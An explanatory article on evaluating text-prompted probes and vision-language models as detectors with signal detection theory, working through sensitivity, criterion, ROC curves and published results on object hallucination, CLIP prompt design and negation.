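# Text-prompted probes as detectors: measuring sensitivity, response bias and false alarms

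## What a text-prompted probe is and why it needs the measures of a detector

A text-prompted probe is a detector built from a written description of what it should look for. The description may be a phrase, a question or a pair of contrasting sentences. Software turns it into a rule that scores each new case, which may be an image, a user's message, or the internal state of a language model while it works on an answer. A high score counts as evidence that the described concept is present. Developers use these probes to look for unsafe images, harmful requests, deception and similar things when there is too much material for people to check by hand.

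Text-prompted probes are attractive mainly because adding a new concept takes about as much effort as writing a new sentence. To build an ordinary safety classifier, a team gathers thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, labels them under a written policy, and trains a model on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from what the labelled examples have in common. If the policy changes, the team must train again. Labelled conversations are also scarce for the concepts that developers most want to monitor, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026).

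But a probe's score may not track what its sentence describes, so we need to measure whether it does. We can use the measures of signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed from the 1950s on to study people who had to decide from noisy evidence whether a faint tone or a flash of light had occurred.

### From a phrase and a picture to a score

To compare a phrase with a photograph, a model first turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The two lists have the same length. You can picture an embedding as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension for each number. The individual numbers usually have no meaning that anyone could name, and the comparison depends on how similar the arrows' directions are.

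The best-known model of this sort is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one network for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a vector. Training adjusted both networks on batches of pairs so that each image's vector moved towards the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of the other texts in the batch. After enough training, the vector for the words "a photo of a cat" is close to the vector for a picture of a cat, an example from *Generative Models* (2026).

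The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) defines it as the dot product (the two vectors multiplied number by number, with the products added up) divided by the lengths of both vectors. Without the division, a vector could score high merely because it is long. Software typically scales every vector to length one first, so the dot product is already the cosine similarity. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) rely on this in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*.

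Suppose embeddings had only two numbers instead of hundreds. The phrase "a photo of a weapon" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a picture of a rifle on a table becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a picture of a fruit bowl becomes (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length one. To score each picture, we multiply its numbers by the matching numbers for the phrase and add the products. The rifle scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the fruit bowl scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

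The fruit bowl's score of 0.28 is a position on a scale, not a 28 per cent probability that the bowl contains a weapon. Someone still has to choose the score above which an image counts as showing a weapon, because the phrase doesn't supply one. A threshold of 0.6 would flag the rifle and pass the fruit. The usual demonstrations of CLIP don't need a threshold, because they compare several labels for each image and pick the one with the highest score. A detector for a single concept may have no other label to compare, and then it needs a threshold.

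This calculation is also called a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights normally come from training on labelled examples, but in the weapon example the text network produced them directly, as 0.8 and 0.6. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP's text side as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from words, and Uselis and colleagues use the phrase "prompts as linear probes".

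Embeddings are a network's final output, and activations are the intermediate lists of numbers it calculates at each layer. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it has a vector for each token. An activation probe reads those vectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses such probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitored model already calculates its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation, and when a score passes the threshold the system can intervene before the model continues writing. Those probes were trained on labelled prompts, so they aren't text-prompted, but a linear probe uses the same arithmetic wherever its weights came from.

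### Three ways to build a detector from text

One method, used in the weapon example, is to compare a text vector with an image vector. This requires a model like CLIP, which represents text and images in the same vector space.

Another way is to build a direction inside a language model. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives an AI agent a recipe for doing this from only the name of a concept. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences, and the sentences in each pair differ only in the word that carries the concept. For weapons, a pair might be "He put the rifle on the table" and "He put the ladle on the table". The agent collects the model's activation at that word in each sentence, averages the activations on each side and subtracts one average from the other. Whatever the sentences share, such as grammar and setting, should cancel, and the remaining difference is used as the direction for the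 concept. To score a new case, the agent takes the dot product of its activation with that direction. The sign shows which side of the concept the case leans towards, and the size shows how strongly.

The remaining way is to ask a model a direct question and treat its answer as the detection. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. They take a written policy and the content to judge under it, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A developer who runs a video game forum could write a policy on posts that discuss cheating and use it the same day.

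Unlike the other two designs, a direct question may return only a yes or no. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini models as classifiers by placing a detection prompt in front of the text to check, and got a decision with no threshold to adjust. Signal detection theory still treats such a decision as if it had a threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains for language models, the theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some level, whether or not anyone else can see that level. Sometimes the score can be recovered. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which presents a Google model for checking images against a safety policy, has the model answer "Yes" or "No" and then compares the likelihoods the model gave to the two words. This produces a continuous score on which users can set their own threshold.

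### What "zero-shot" excludes

People often call these detectors zero-shot, which means only that the scoring rule was built without labelled examples of the target concept.

A zero-shot model may have met the concept in training. CLIP's training data came from the open internet, where pictures of rifles with captions about rifles are not rare. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) questions how much the label means for such models, since nobody knew to what extent the pretraining data already covered the test concepts. Developers may also have used labelled data. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on full validation sets while developing it, and that such sets often hold thousands of examples, which is unrealistic for a true zero-shot situation. A developer who tries twenty wordings on labelled images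 and keeps the best one has done something similar on a small scale. The threshold may also be chosen from data, and the scoring rule is still zero-shot.

Some cases are borderline. ShieldGemma 2 was fine-tuned on labelled images for three policies: sexual content, violence and dangerous content. For those three it is not zero-shot in any useful sense, even though every request contains the policy in words. The model will also apply a new policy that a user writes, on gambling for example, and there the term fits better. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool that it trained by rewarding matches with experts' judgments under written policies. The tool's skill in applying a policy therefore also came partly from labelled cases. Checkervarty starts from a written definition and one hand-made contrasting example, has a language model write labelled conversations, and trains a probe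 on them. Nearly everything in that procedure comes from text, but the probe still learns from labelled examples, so strictly it falls outside the definition. I think most researchers would admit that the line between a description and a training set is a matter of convention when both can consist of contrasting sentences.

 

### Four outcomes, and what accuracy hides

Once a probe has a threshold, each case has one of four outcomes. If the image contains a weapon, the probe either flags the image (a hit) or passes it (a miss). If the image contains no weapon, the probe either flags it (a false alarm) or passes it (a correct rejection).

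The hit rate is the proportion of weapon images that the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of weapon-free images that it flags. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate, so neither adds information. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of flags that are wrong. That share also depends on how common weapons are among the images, so it can be large when weapons are rare, even if the false-alarm rate is small.

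Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right, so it combines hits and correct rejections in one number. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) gives the simplest example of how this can mislead. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, a model that always answers yes scores 50 per cent, whatever the images show. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. The two invented probes below are each run on the same 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a weapon.

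| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 200 images with a weapon) | 20 | 196 |
| Misses | 180 | 4 |
| False alarms (of 800 images without one) | 80 | 256 |
| Correct rejections | 720 | 544 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% |

Both probes get 740 images right. Probe A, however, flags one image in ten whether or not there is a weapon in it. Its flags carry no information, and a lottery with the same odds would do as well. Its accuracy looks respectable only because most of the images contain no weapon and it passes most images. (A probe that never flagged anything would reach 80 per cent on this set and beat them both.)

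Probe B finds nearly every weapon but also flags about a third of the harmless pictures, which would be unacceptable for many uses. Raising the threshold may fix this. Suppose B then flags 180 of the 200 weapons and 80 of the 800 other images. It now raises as many false alarms as A but catches nine times as many weapons. Changing the threshold would not help A. If A's scores are equally high with and without a weapon, a threshold low enough to flag half the weapons will also flag about half of the other images. The developer would have to change the prompt's wording or the model, or give up on the concept.

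Accuracy alone may not show whether a detector needs a new threshold or needs replacing. Cacioli (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that the standard measures of how well a language model's confidence matches its correctness mix its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency to be confident or cautious. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), and the ROC curve shows how the rates of hits and false alarms change as the threshold moves.

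Anyone relying on a text-prompted probe therefore needs to know whether it detects the concept at all, which A does not, and how readily it reports the concept, which is B's problem. The table doesn't show what else sets the probe off. B's 256 false alarms could be a random scatter of pictures, or they could be nearly all toy guns, kitchen knives and police uniforms. In the second case, the phrase "a photo of a weapon" has produced a detector for something broader than weapons, and its false-alarm rate will be much higher on pictures from a toy shop's catalogue. Kramár and colleagues face this problem in detecting cyberattacks, because harmful prompts closely resemble everyday requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. Almost any detector of cyberattacks would look good if the harmless prompts in its test set were about cookery.

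## Sensitivity and criterion: the formulas and a worked example

Signal detection theory models the distribution of a detector's scores as two overlapping curves, one for when the concept is absent and another, further to the right, for when it is present. Some harmless pictures score higher than some pictures of weapons, so any threshold will produce mistakes. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves, and the criterion is the position of the threshold relative to them. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out the theory in 1954, building on statistical decision theory. *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (Green and Swets, 1966) then made it a standard tool for studying perception.

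### Deriving the measures

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the simplest version, which assumes that both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Scores have no natural unit, so we can set the mean of the "absent" curve to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The mean of the "present" curve is then the sensitivity, d′. We call the threshold t.

We also need to convert proportions into standard deviations. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and its inverse, z, does the conversion. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

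The false-alarm rate F is the share of the "absent" curve above t, which is Φ(−t) because the curve is symmetrical. The hit rate H is the share of the "present" curve above t, which is Φ(d′ − t). Taking z of both rates gives z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes t:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint between the curves lies at d′/2, and the criterion c is the distance of the threshold from that midpoint, t − d′/2. In terms of the two rates:

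c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the threshold lies to the left of the midpoint and the detector tends to say "present". (Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the "absent" curve instead, so it is worth checking the definition before comparing values of c from different publications.)

When c is 0, a d′ of 1 means 69 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms, a d′ of 2 means 84 and 16 per cent, and a d′ of 3 means 93 and 7 per cent. The invented Probe B, which flagged 98 per cent of weapons and 32 per cent of other images, has a d′ of 2.52 and a c of −0.79. At the higher threshold, where it flagged 90 per cent of weapons and 10 per cent of other images, its d′ is 2.56 and its c is 0. Raising the threshold changed the criterion but left sensitivity almost the same. Probe A, which flagged 10 per cent of weapons and 10 per cent of other images, has a d′ of 0.

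Some authors describe the threshold with a ratio, β, which is the height of the "present" curve at t divided by the height of the "absent" curve. The heights are proportional to exp(−(t − d′)²/2) and exp(−t²/2). The logarithm of their ratio is d′t − d′²/2, or d′ times (t − d′/2), and therefore:

ln β = c·d′

A β of 2 means the detector outputs "present" only when the score is at least twice as likely with the concept as without it. Base rates and the seriousness of mistakes affect the choice of threshold by determining the best value of β.

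The last formula gives the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The difference between two such scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent scores add up. The chance that the difference is above zero is:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. Landy proves that the AUROC is also how often an ideal observer would correctly pick which of two cases contains the signal.

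### LLaVA on the POPE test

Hits and false alarms are enough to calculate d′ and c for a model that answers direct questions about pictures. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that supplies both, called Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE). Every question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" for half of them.

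POPE has three splits, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random split uses any objects that the picture lacks. The popular split uses absent objects that are common across the whole image collection, and the adversarial split uses absent objects that often appear together with something in the picture, such as a fork when there is a dining table but no fork. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), each split has three "yes" and three "no" questions for each of 500 images, or 1,500 of each kind.

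Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran POPE on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, before and after applying a fix called CAST. They had noticed that LLaVA draws more on the image when asked for a description than when asked a different question. CAST records the average difference this makes to the outputs of certain internal components (attention heads) and adds it to the outputs of 100 of them while the model answers. They conclude that CAST substantially reduces LLaVA's "yes-bias", and they give the counts for two splits.

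On the popular split, LLaVA originally output "yes" for 1,360 of the 1,500 objects that were present and for 274 of the 1,500 that were absent, so H is 0.907 and F is 0.183. From a table of the normal distribution, z(H) is 1.321 and z(F) is −0.905. This gives d′ = 1.321 + 0.905 = 2.226 and c = −½(1.321 − 0.905) = −0.208. The same calculation gives the other columns.

| | Popular, before | Popular, after | Random, before | Random, after |
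|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 1,500) | 1,360 | 1,277 | 1,340 | 1,290 |
| False alarms (of 1,500) | 274 | 120 | 197 | 83 |
| H | 90.7% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| F | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| z(H) | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| z(F) | −0.91 | −1.41 | −1.12 | −1.60 |
| **d′** | 2.23 | 2.45 | 2.36 | 2.68 |
| **c** | −0.21 | +0.18 | −0.06 | +0.26 |
| β | 0.63 | 1.56 | 0.86 | 1.99 |
| AUROC implied by d′ | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
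| Accuracy | 86.2% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 90.2% |
| F1 | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 89.8% |

On the popular split, c rises by 0.39 and d′ by 0.22, so most of the change is in the criterion. If CAST had moved only the criterion and left d′ at 2.23, LLaVA would have raised about 147 false alarms. The actual number fell from 274 to 120, so the criterion could account for about 127 of the 154 that disappeared, or about 112 if we apply the change in d′ first. LLaVA avoids most of these mistakes by saying "yes" less often, and it also misses 83 more of the objects that are there.

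The rise in d′ is probably more than noise, if the equal-variance model holds. If we treat the answers as independent, a 95 per cent interval for the rise runs from about 0.05 to 0.39 on the popular split and from 0.14 to 0.49 on the random split. On the random split, d′ and c rise by nearly the same amount, 0.31 and 0.32.

Describing this as removing a bias is odd, though, because on the popular split a lean towards "yes" becomes a lean towards "no" of almost the same size. On the random split, LLaVA had hardly any bias before the fix and has a clear one afterwards.

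### Why d′ depends on the negatives

Before the fix, the same model has a d′ of 2.36 on the random split and 2.23 on the popular split. It outputs "yes" more often for an absent object when that object is common, which raises z(F) from −1.12 to −0.91 and would by itself lower d′ by 0.21. A slightly higher hit rate on the popular split offsets 0.08 of that drop.

The main results in *CAST* show the effect of the negatives more cleanly. For these, Li, Ye and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of "yes" answers that are correct. But the hit and false-alarm rates can be calculated from these two figures because "yes" is the correct answer to exactly half the questions. The unmodified LLaVA has a hit rate of 72.8 per cent on all three splits, while its false-alarm rate is 6.2 per cent on the random split, 9.0 on the popular and 14.8 on the adversarial.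 Its d′ therefore falls from 2.14 to 1.95 to 1.65.

The criterion changes too, from +0.47 to +0.37 to +0.22, although the threshold stays the same. Harder negatives have higher scores, so the "absent" curve and the midpoint both move to the right, which leaves the threshold less far above the midpoint. Both d′ and c therefore depend on the set of negatives as well as the detector.

These figures also conflict with the counts in the table. In the main results, the unmodified LLaVA leans towards "no" on the popular split, with a c of +0.37, whereas the counts give −0.21. CAST then lowers c to +0.16, a shift towards "yes" rather than away from it, and raises d′ from 1.95 to 2.41. The false-alarm rate hardly changes on the popular split (9.0 to 8.6 per cent) and rises on the adversarial split, from 14.8 to 16.6 per cent. For the main results, LLaVA drew its answers at random according to the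 probabilities it gave them. Li, Ye and colleagues don't say how it answered when they made the counts, or explain the difference. The claim that CAST corrects a yes-bias therefore depends on which of their two baselines we use, although d′ rises with both.

### What accuracy, F1 and calibration error mix together

Accuracy can rise merely because a detector's criterion has shifted. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) showed this in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* for a family of fixes called contrastive decoding. One of them, visual contrastive decoding, compares the model's answer probabilities for the picture with those for a distorted copy, and is meant to suppress answers the model would give without properly using the picture. They reported accuracy and the share of "yes" answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from which H and F can be calculated.

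| | COCO images, random split | GQA images, adversarial split |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% → 88.6% | 80.9% → 78.0% |
| H | 76.3% → 85.0% | 84.9% → 91.3% |
| F | 2.1% → 7.8% | 23.1% → 35.3% |
| d′ | 2.75 → 2.46 | 1.77 → 1.74 |
| c | +0.66 → +0.19 | −0.15 → −0.49 |

Contrastive decoding pushes LLaVA towards "yes" on both sets of images. On the COCO images the model leaned towards "no", so the push moves it closer to the midpoint and raises accuracy. On the GQA images it already leaned towards "yes", so accuracy falls. Sensitivity doesn't rise on either set. Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the questions, and got comparable gains.

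F1 has the further weakness of leaving out correct rejections. A detector that says "yes" to everything gets an F1 of 66.7 per cent on POPE. In the original tests by Li, Du and colleagues, the model mPLUG-Owl said "yes" to 96 per cent of the questions in the random split and got an F1 of 68.1 per cent, with an accuracy of 53.3 per cent. Both figures make it look nearly useless. But its hit rate of 99.5 per cent and false-alarm rate of 92.9 per cent give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −2.0. If the Gaussian model is roughly right so far from the midpoint, mPLUG-Owl could tell present from absent objects to some extent, but its very low threshold hid this ability. F1 also changes with the base rate. If the object were present in only one picture in ten, saying "yes" to everything would give an F1 of 18 per cent.

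Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a detector assigns and how often it is right. It can be zero for a detector with no sensitivity, such as one that assigns 50 per cent to every POPE question. Halving every probability from a good detector usually increases the calibration error but doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same. A low calibration error is still useful for reading the scores as probabilities.

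Accuracy and sensitivity can rank models differently. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a photograph or an AI image. They weighted the two classes equally when calculating accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol had a higher accuracy than Anthropic's claude-fable-5 (92.8 per cent against 88.6 per cent) but a lower d′ (3.13 against 3.41). I wouldn't put much weight on the order by d′, since the two models' intervals overlap, but their criteria clearly differ. Claude-fable-5 had a c of −0.97 and called nearly a quarter of the photographs AI-generated. Gpt-5.6-sol leaned towards "real", with a c of +0.44, even though its average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

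### Rates of exactly 0 or 1

Claude-fable-5 flagged all 132 of the AI images, which is awkward for the formulas because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which replaces a rate of x out of n with

(x + 0.5)/(n + 1)

The corrected hit rate is 132.5/133 = 0.996, and z(H) is 2.67. The model flagged 15 of the 66 photographs, so the corrected false-alarm rate is 15.5/67 = 0.231, and z(F) is −0.73. These z-scores give the d′ of 3.41 and the c of −0.97. Kim and colleagues report that without the correction their software returned a d′ of 5.50, which reflected only the software's limit on extreme rates.

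The correction assumes that a detector with a perfect score would eventually make an error, so the corrected d′ for a perfect score rises with the number of images tested. If claude-fable-5 had flagged 1,320 out of 1,320 AI images, with the same results on photographs, its d′ would be about 4.1.

Some researchers correct only rates of 0 or 1. Landy cites work by Hautus that found less bias when the correction is applied to every rate. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* does this before calculating d′ and c for pairs of animal photographs. The correction makes almost no difference when samples are large and rates aren't close to 0 or 1. It would change each d′ in the *CAST* table by less than 0.01.

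### When the curves have different widths

The equal-variance assumption often fails. Pictures that contain a weapon may vary more in their scores than pictures that don't, since some show a rifle in full view and others a knife handle behind a curtain. Let the "absent" curve have a standard deviation of 1 as before, and let the "present" curve have a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ. Then z(F) is still −t, but z(H) is (m − t)/σ. Writing s for 1/σ gives

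z(H) = s·m + s·z(F)

If we plot z(H) against z(F) for many thresholds, we get a straight line with a slope of s. This plot is the z-transformed ROC curve. A slope of 1 means equal widths, and a slope below 1 means that the "present" curve is wider. The usual measure of sensitivity is then d_a, which divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

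When s is 1, d_a equals d′. The AUROC is Φ(d_a/√2). (Cacioli prints the formula with s attached to z(H), but with this definition of s it belongs to z(F).)

Cacioli measured these slopes for three small language models. Each model answered factual questions, and the probability it gave to its own answer was used as the score for whether that answer was right. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and the reported values at an ordinary setting ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. With slopes like these, the equal-variance d′ changes when only the threshold moves.

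In *CAST*, the line through the "before" and "after" points of the popular split has a slope of 0.56. If that were LLaVA's true slope, both points would lie on the same ROC curve, with a d_a of 2.25, and CAST would have improved only the criterion. Cacioli's results make such a slope plausible, though they come from different models and a different task. On the random split, the line would need a slope of 0.35, lower than any Cacioli reports, so some real gain in sensitivity seems likelier there. Contrastive decoding also appeared to lower d′ on the COCO images, but a slope of 0.52 would explain that fall without any loss of sensitivity.

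Two points can't settle this, because any two points lie on some line. Li, Ye and colleagues could draw the whole curve before and after the fix from the probabilities that LLaVA assigned to "yes" and "no" for each question.

### What to report when scores are not Gaussian

The Gaussian formulas require only that some order-preserving rescaling of the scores would make both distributions normal. The raw scores need not be normal, because H and F stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the cases in order. A straight z-transformed ROC curve is evidence that a suitable rescaling exists. Some measures require stronger assumptions than others.

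| Measure | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| H and F | Correct labels and a fixed threshold |
| AUROC calculated from the scores | Correct labels and a meaningful order of scores |
| d′, c and β from one pair of rates | Normal curves of equal width |
| d_a | Normal curves, possibly of different widths, and rates at several thresholds |

Cacioli's results show the risk of relying on the Gaussian measures alone. At the same setting, Mistral had a d_a of 1.97 and Llama-3-Instruct had 1.39, and Cacioli concludes that Mistral was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the AUROC calculated directly from the scores was lower for Mistral (0.713) than for Llama (0.773). A d_a of 1.97 should correspond to an AUROC of about 0.92. Cacioli also found that grouping the scores differently changed Mistral's d_a by 0.45 on average, while the AUROC was stable. When the two measures disagree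 this much, the AUROC is the safer guide to sensitivity.

The choice of curve may matter less for ranking detectors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* compares Gaussian estimates for 21 language models with estimates based on the logistic curve, which has somewhat heavier tails. The two methods rank the models by sensitivity almost identically (rank agreement 0.99). Their agreement on the criterion c is only 0.77, but it rises to 0.99 when c is divided by d′. A ranking by bias can therefore depend on the units used for the threshold.

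The approach can also be tested empirically, because something that changes only a detector's willingness to say "yes" should move c and leave d′ alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports 14 usable comparisons in which the experimenters tried to bias language models' judgments of texts. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three, and the average change in d′ was 0.10. Cacioli found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, moved the criterion but also raised the AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.15, even though the models gave fewer right answers. Temperature changes the answers as well as the scores, so changing it does more than move a threshold.

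For a probe whose score distributions are not Gaussian, developers can report the AUROC calculated from its scores, the ROC curve, and the four counts at the threshold in use. The curve is needed because two probes with the same AUROC may find very different shares of the positives when few false alarms are allowed. The four counts require no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and a reader can use them to calculate H, F, accuracy and F1, and to try out d′ and c.

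## How a text prompt becomes a detector for images

CLIP can score any picture against the phrase "a photo of a weapon", but a detector also needs a cut-off. Sometimes a developer chooses one from data. Often the cut-off is implicit in the scoring rule, because the choice of a second prompt or list of labels determines how readily the detector reports a weapon. Two detectors can therefore use the same CLIP model and phrase but have very different criteria.

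### From template to decision

A detector with a single prompt works in five steps:

1. The developer puts the concept's name into a template such as "a photo of a ___", so that it resembles a caption. (The choice of template also shifts the scores.)
2. CLIP's text network turns the sentence into a vector t of length one, which the software reuses for every picture.
3. The image network turns each picture into a vector v, also of length one.
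4. The software calculates their cosine similarity, v·t.
5. It flags the picture if v·t is above a threshold θ.

A linear probe flags a case when w·v + b > 0, where w holds the weights and b is a constant called the bias. Rearranging the rule in step 5 gives t·v − θ > 0, so w is t and b is −θ. Training on labelled examples would set both w and b, but the prompt supplies only w, so a developer can build the detector from words alone but can't learn its false-alarm rate from them.

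Since every vector has length one, we can picture the images as points on a sphere. The detector flags the points inside a circle around t. Changing θ makes the circle larger or smaller, which moves only the criterion. Rewording the prompt moves the centre of the circle, which can also change sensitivity.

The same t has to work for every picture, whatever else is in it. Uselis and colleagues worked out what embeddings this requires. Ideally, an image's vector is a sum of parts, one for each concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. The score of a rifle in a kitchen is then t·(rifle part) + t·(kitchen part). If t is at right angles to both the kitchen part and the street part, the second term is zero in either setting, and the rifle scores the same in both. They found this structure only partially in CLIP and similar models. To the extent that it is missing, scores vary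 with the setting, which widens both score distributions and lowers d′. This variation also causes false alarms in settings where weapons are common.

### Three scoring rules and their hidden criteria

| Rule | Score | What sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | v·t | The threshold θ |
| A pair of prompts | v·(t₊ − t₋), cut at zero | The wording of the opposite prompt |
| A list of labels | The label's share of a softmax | All the other labels on the list |

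With one prompt, the criterion is visible, but the score also reflects features unrelated to the concept. Suppose a pencil sketch of a rifle has a similarity of 0.22 to "a photo of a weapon", and a photograph of a fruit bowl has 0.23 because it matches "a photo" and the sketch doesn't. Any threshold low enough to flag the sketch will also flag the fruit bowl.

We can correct this by adding an opposite prompt, "a photo of an everyday object", and subtracting its similarity score. If the sketch scores 0.18 on the opposite prompt and the bowl scores 0.25, the differences are +0.04 and −0.02, and a threshold at zero separates them. Since v·t₊ − v·t₋ equals v·(t₊ − t₋), the pair of prompts is still a linear classifier, with t₊ − t₋ as its weights. Anything the two text vectors share, such as the "photo" part, cancels.

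A difference of zero means that the picture is equally similar to both prompts, but this point may not lie midway between the score distributions. If the opposite prompt were "a photo of a landscape", most indoor pictures of metal objects would probably be more similar to the weapon prompt, and the detector would have a very negative c. Developers can avoid this by choosing a threshold for the difference, as they would for any other score, instead of using zero.

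A list of labels needs a rule for dividing up the probability, and the usual one is the softmax. It raises e to the power of each similarity divided by a constant τ, called the temperature, and divides each result by the total:

p(weapon) = exp(s_weapon/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ)

The sum runs over every label on the list. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the picture shows a chef's knife on a chopping board.

| Label | Similarity | Share, three labels | Share, four labels |
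|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a weapon | 0.25 | 99.1% | 26.8% |
| a photo of a landscape | 0.20 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| a photo of a pet | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| a photo of a kitchen tool | 0.26 | not listed | 72.9% |

With three labels, the detector reports a weapon with near certainty. Adding "a photo of a kitchen tool" reverses the decision, though the picture and its similarity to "weapon" are unchanged. We can calculate the hidden threshold. The weapon label gets more than half of the probability exactly when

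s_weapon > τ · ln Σ exp(s_k/τ)

where the sum now leaves out the weapon label. The right-hand side is 0.203 for the short list and 0.260 for the longer one, and the picture's 0.25 lies between them. This threshold also differs from picture to picture, because every picture has its own similarities to the other labels.

Extra labels can only lower the weapon label's share, even when they name weapons. If we add "a photo of a blade" to the three-label list and it also scores 0.25, the two weapon labels get 49.8 per cent each. A detector that requires more than half for "weapon" then does not flag the picture. Adding up the shares of all the weapon labels prevents this.

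Another weakness of the softmax is that it depends only on the differences between similarities. A picture with similarities of 0.12, 0.07 and 0.06 to the three original labels also gets 99.1 per cent for "weapon", although it hardly resembles a weapon. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared softmax scores with raw similarities. They gave CLIP the names of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and tested whether it could tell ImageNet pictures from pictures in four other collections. The average AUROC was 0.747 when the score was the highest softmax share and 0.888 when it was the highest raw similarity. The task was to detect whether a picture belonged to any of a thousand classes, so the gap may be different for a detector of one concept.

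### Why "a photo with no weapon" is a weak opposite

"A photo with no weapon" works badly as the opposite of "a photo of a weapon", although it seems the natural choice. If we treat each text vector as a rough sum of its parts, "a photo of a weapon" is "photo" + "weapon", and its opposite is "photo" + "weapon" + "no". Subtracting the opposite cancels both "photo" and "weapon" and leaves only minus "no", so the result has lost the only part that matched pictures of weapons. Subtracting plain "a photo" instead leaves the "weapon" part.

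The "no" part could still help if CLIP had learned to associate "no" with an object's absence. Its training data probably contained few examples of this, because captions mostly describe what a picture shows. Few people captioning a picture of an empty table would mention that it has no weapon, kettle or dog.

Wang and colleagues tested whether CLIP understands negation by comparing pictures of dogs with four kinds of text: dog, cat, "no" dog and "no" cat. The four distributions of similarity were mixed together. If CLIP understood negation, the dog and "no" cat texts would have scored high and the other two low.

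Mohammad and Younis (2026) report error rates for a detector of this kind in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*. To predict which vision-language models would make the fewest mistakes on a new set of images, they needed to know how often people ask about an object that is missing from a scene where one would expect it. Their detector uses CLIP to score how well an image matches "a photo of a fork" and "a photo with no fork", and it classifies the fork as absent when the "no" prompt matches better by more than a set margin. They chose the margin using 1,200 labelled questions about photographs from the COCO collection.

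Here, a positive means the object is missing. The detector flagged 37.7 per cent of the missing objects and 21.3 per cent of the objects that were there, which gives d′ = −0.31 + 0.80 = 0.48 and c = +0.55. If we count presence as positive instead, the hit rate is 78.7 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 62.3 per cent, meaning the detector classifies most missing objects as present. d′ stays the same and c becomes −0.55. A d′ of 0.48 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, not far above chance.

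These were hard cases because every picture without the object contained at least two things that usually appear with it. Absent objects chosen at random would probably be easier. But Mohammad and Younis think the problem affects any detector that relies only on an encoder trained like CLIP, because such encoders score plausible but absent objects much like present ones. For two other image collections, they used a conventional object detector to judge whether an object was absent.

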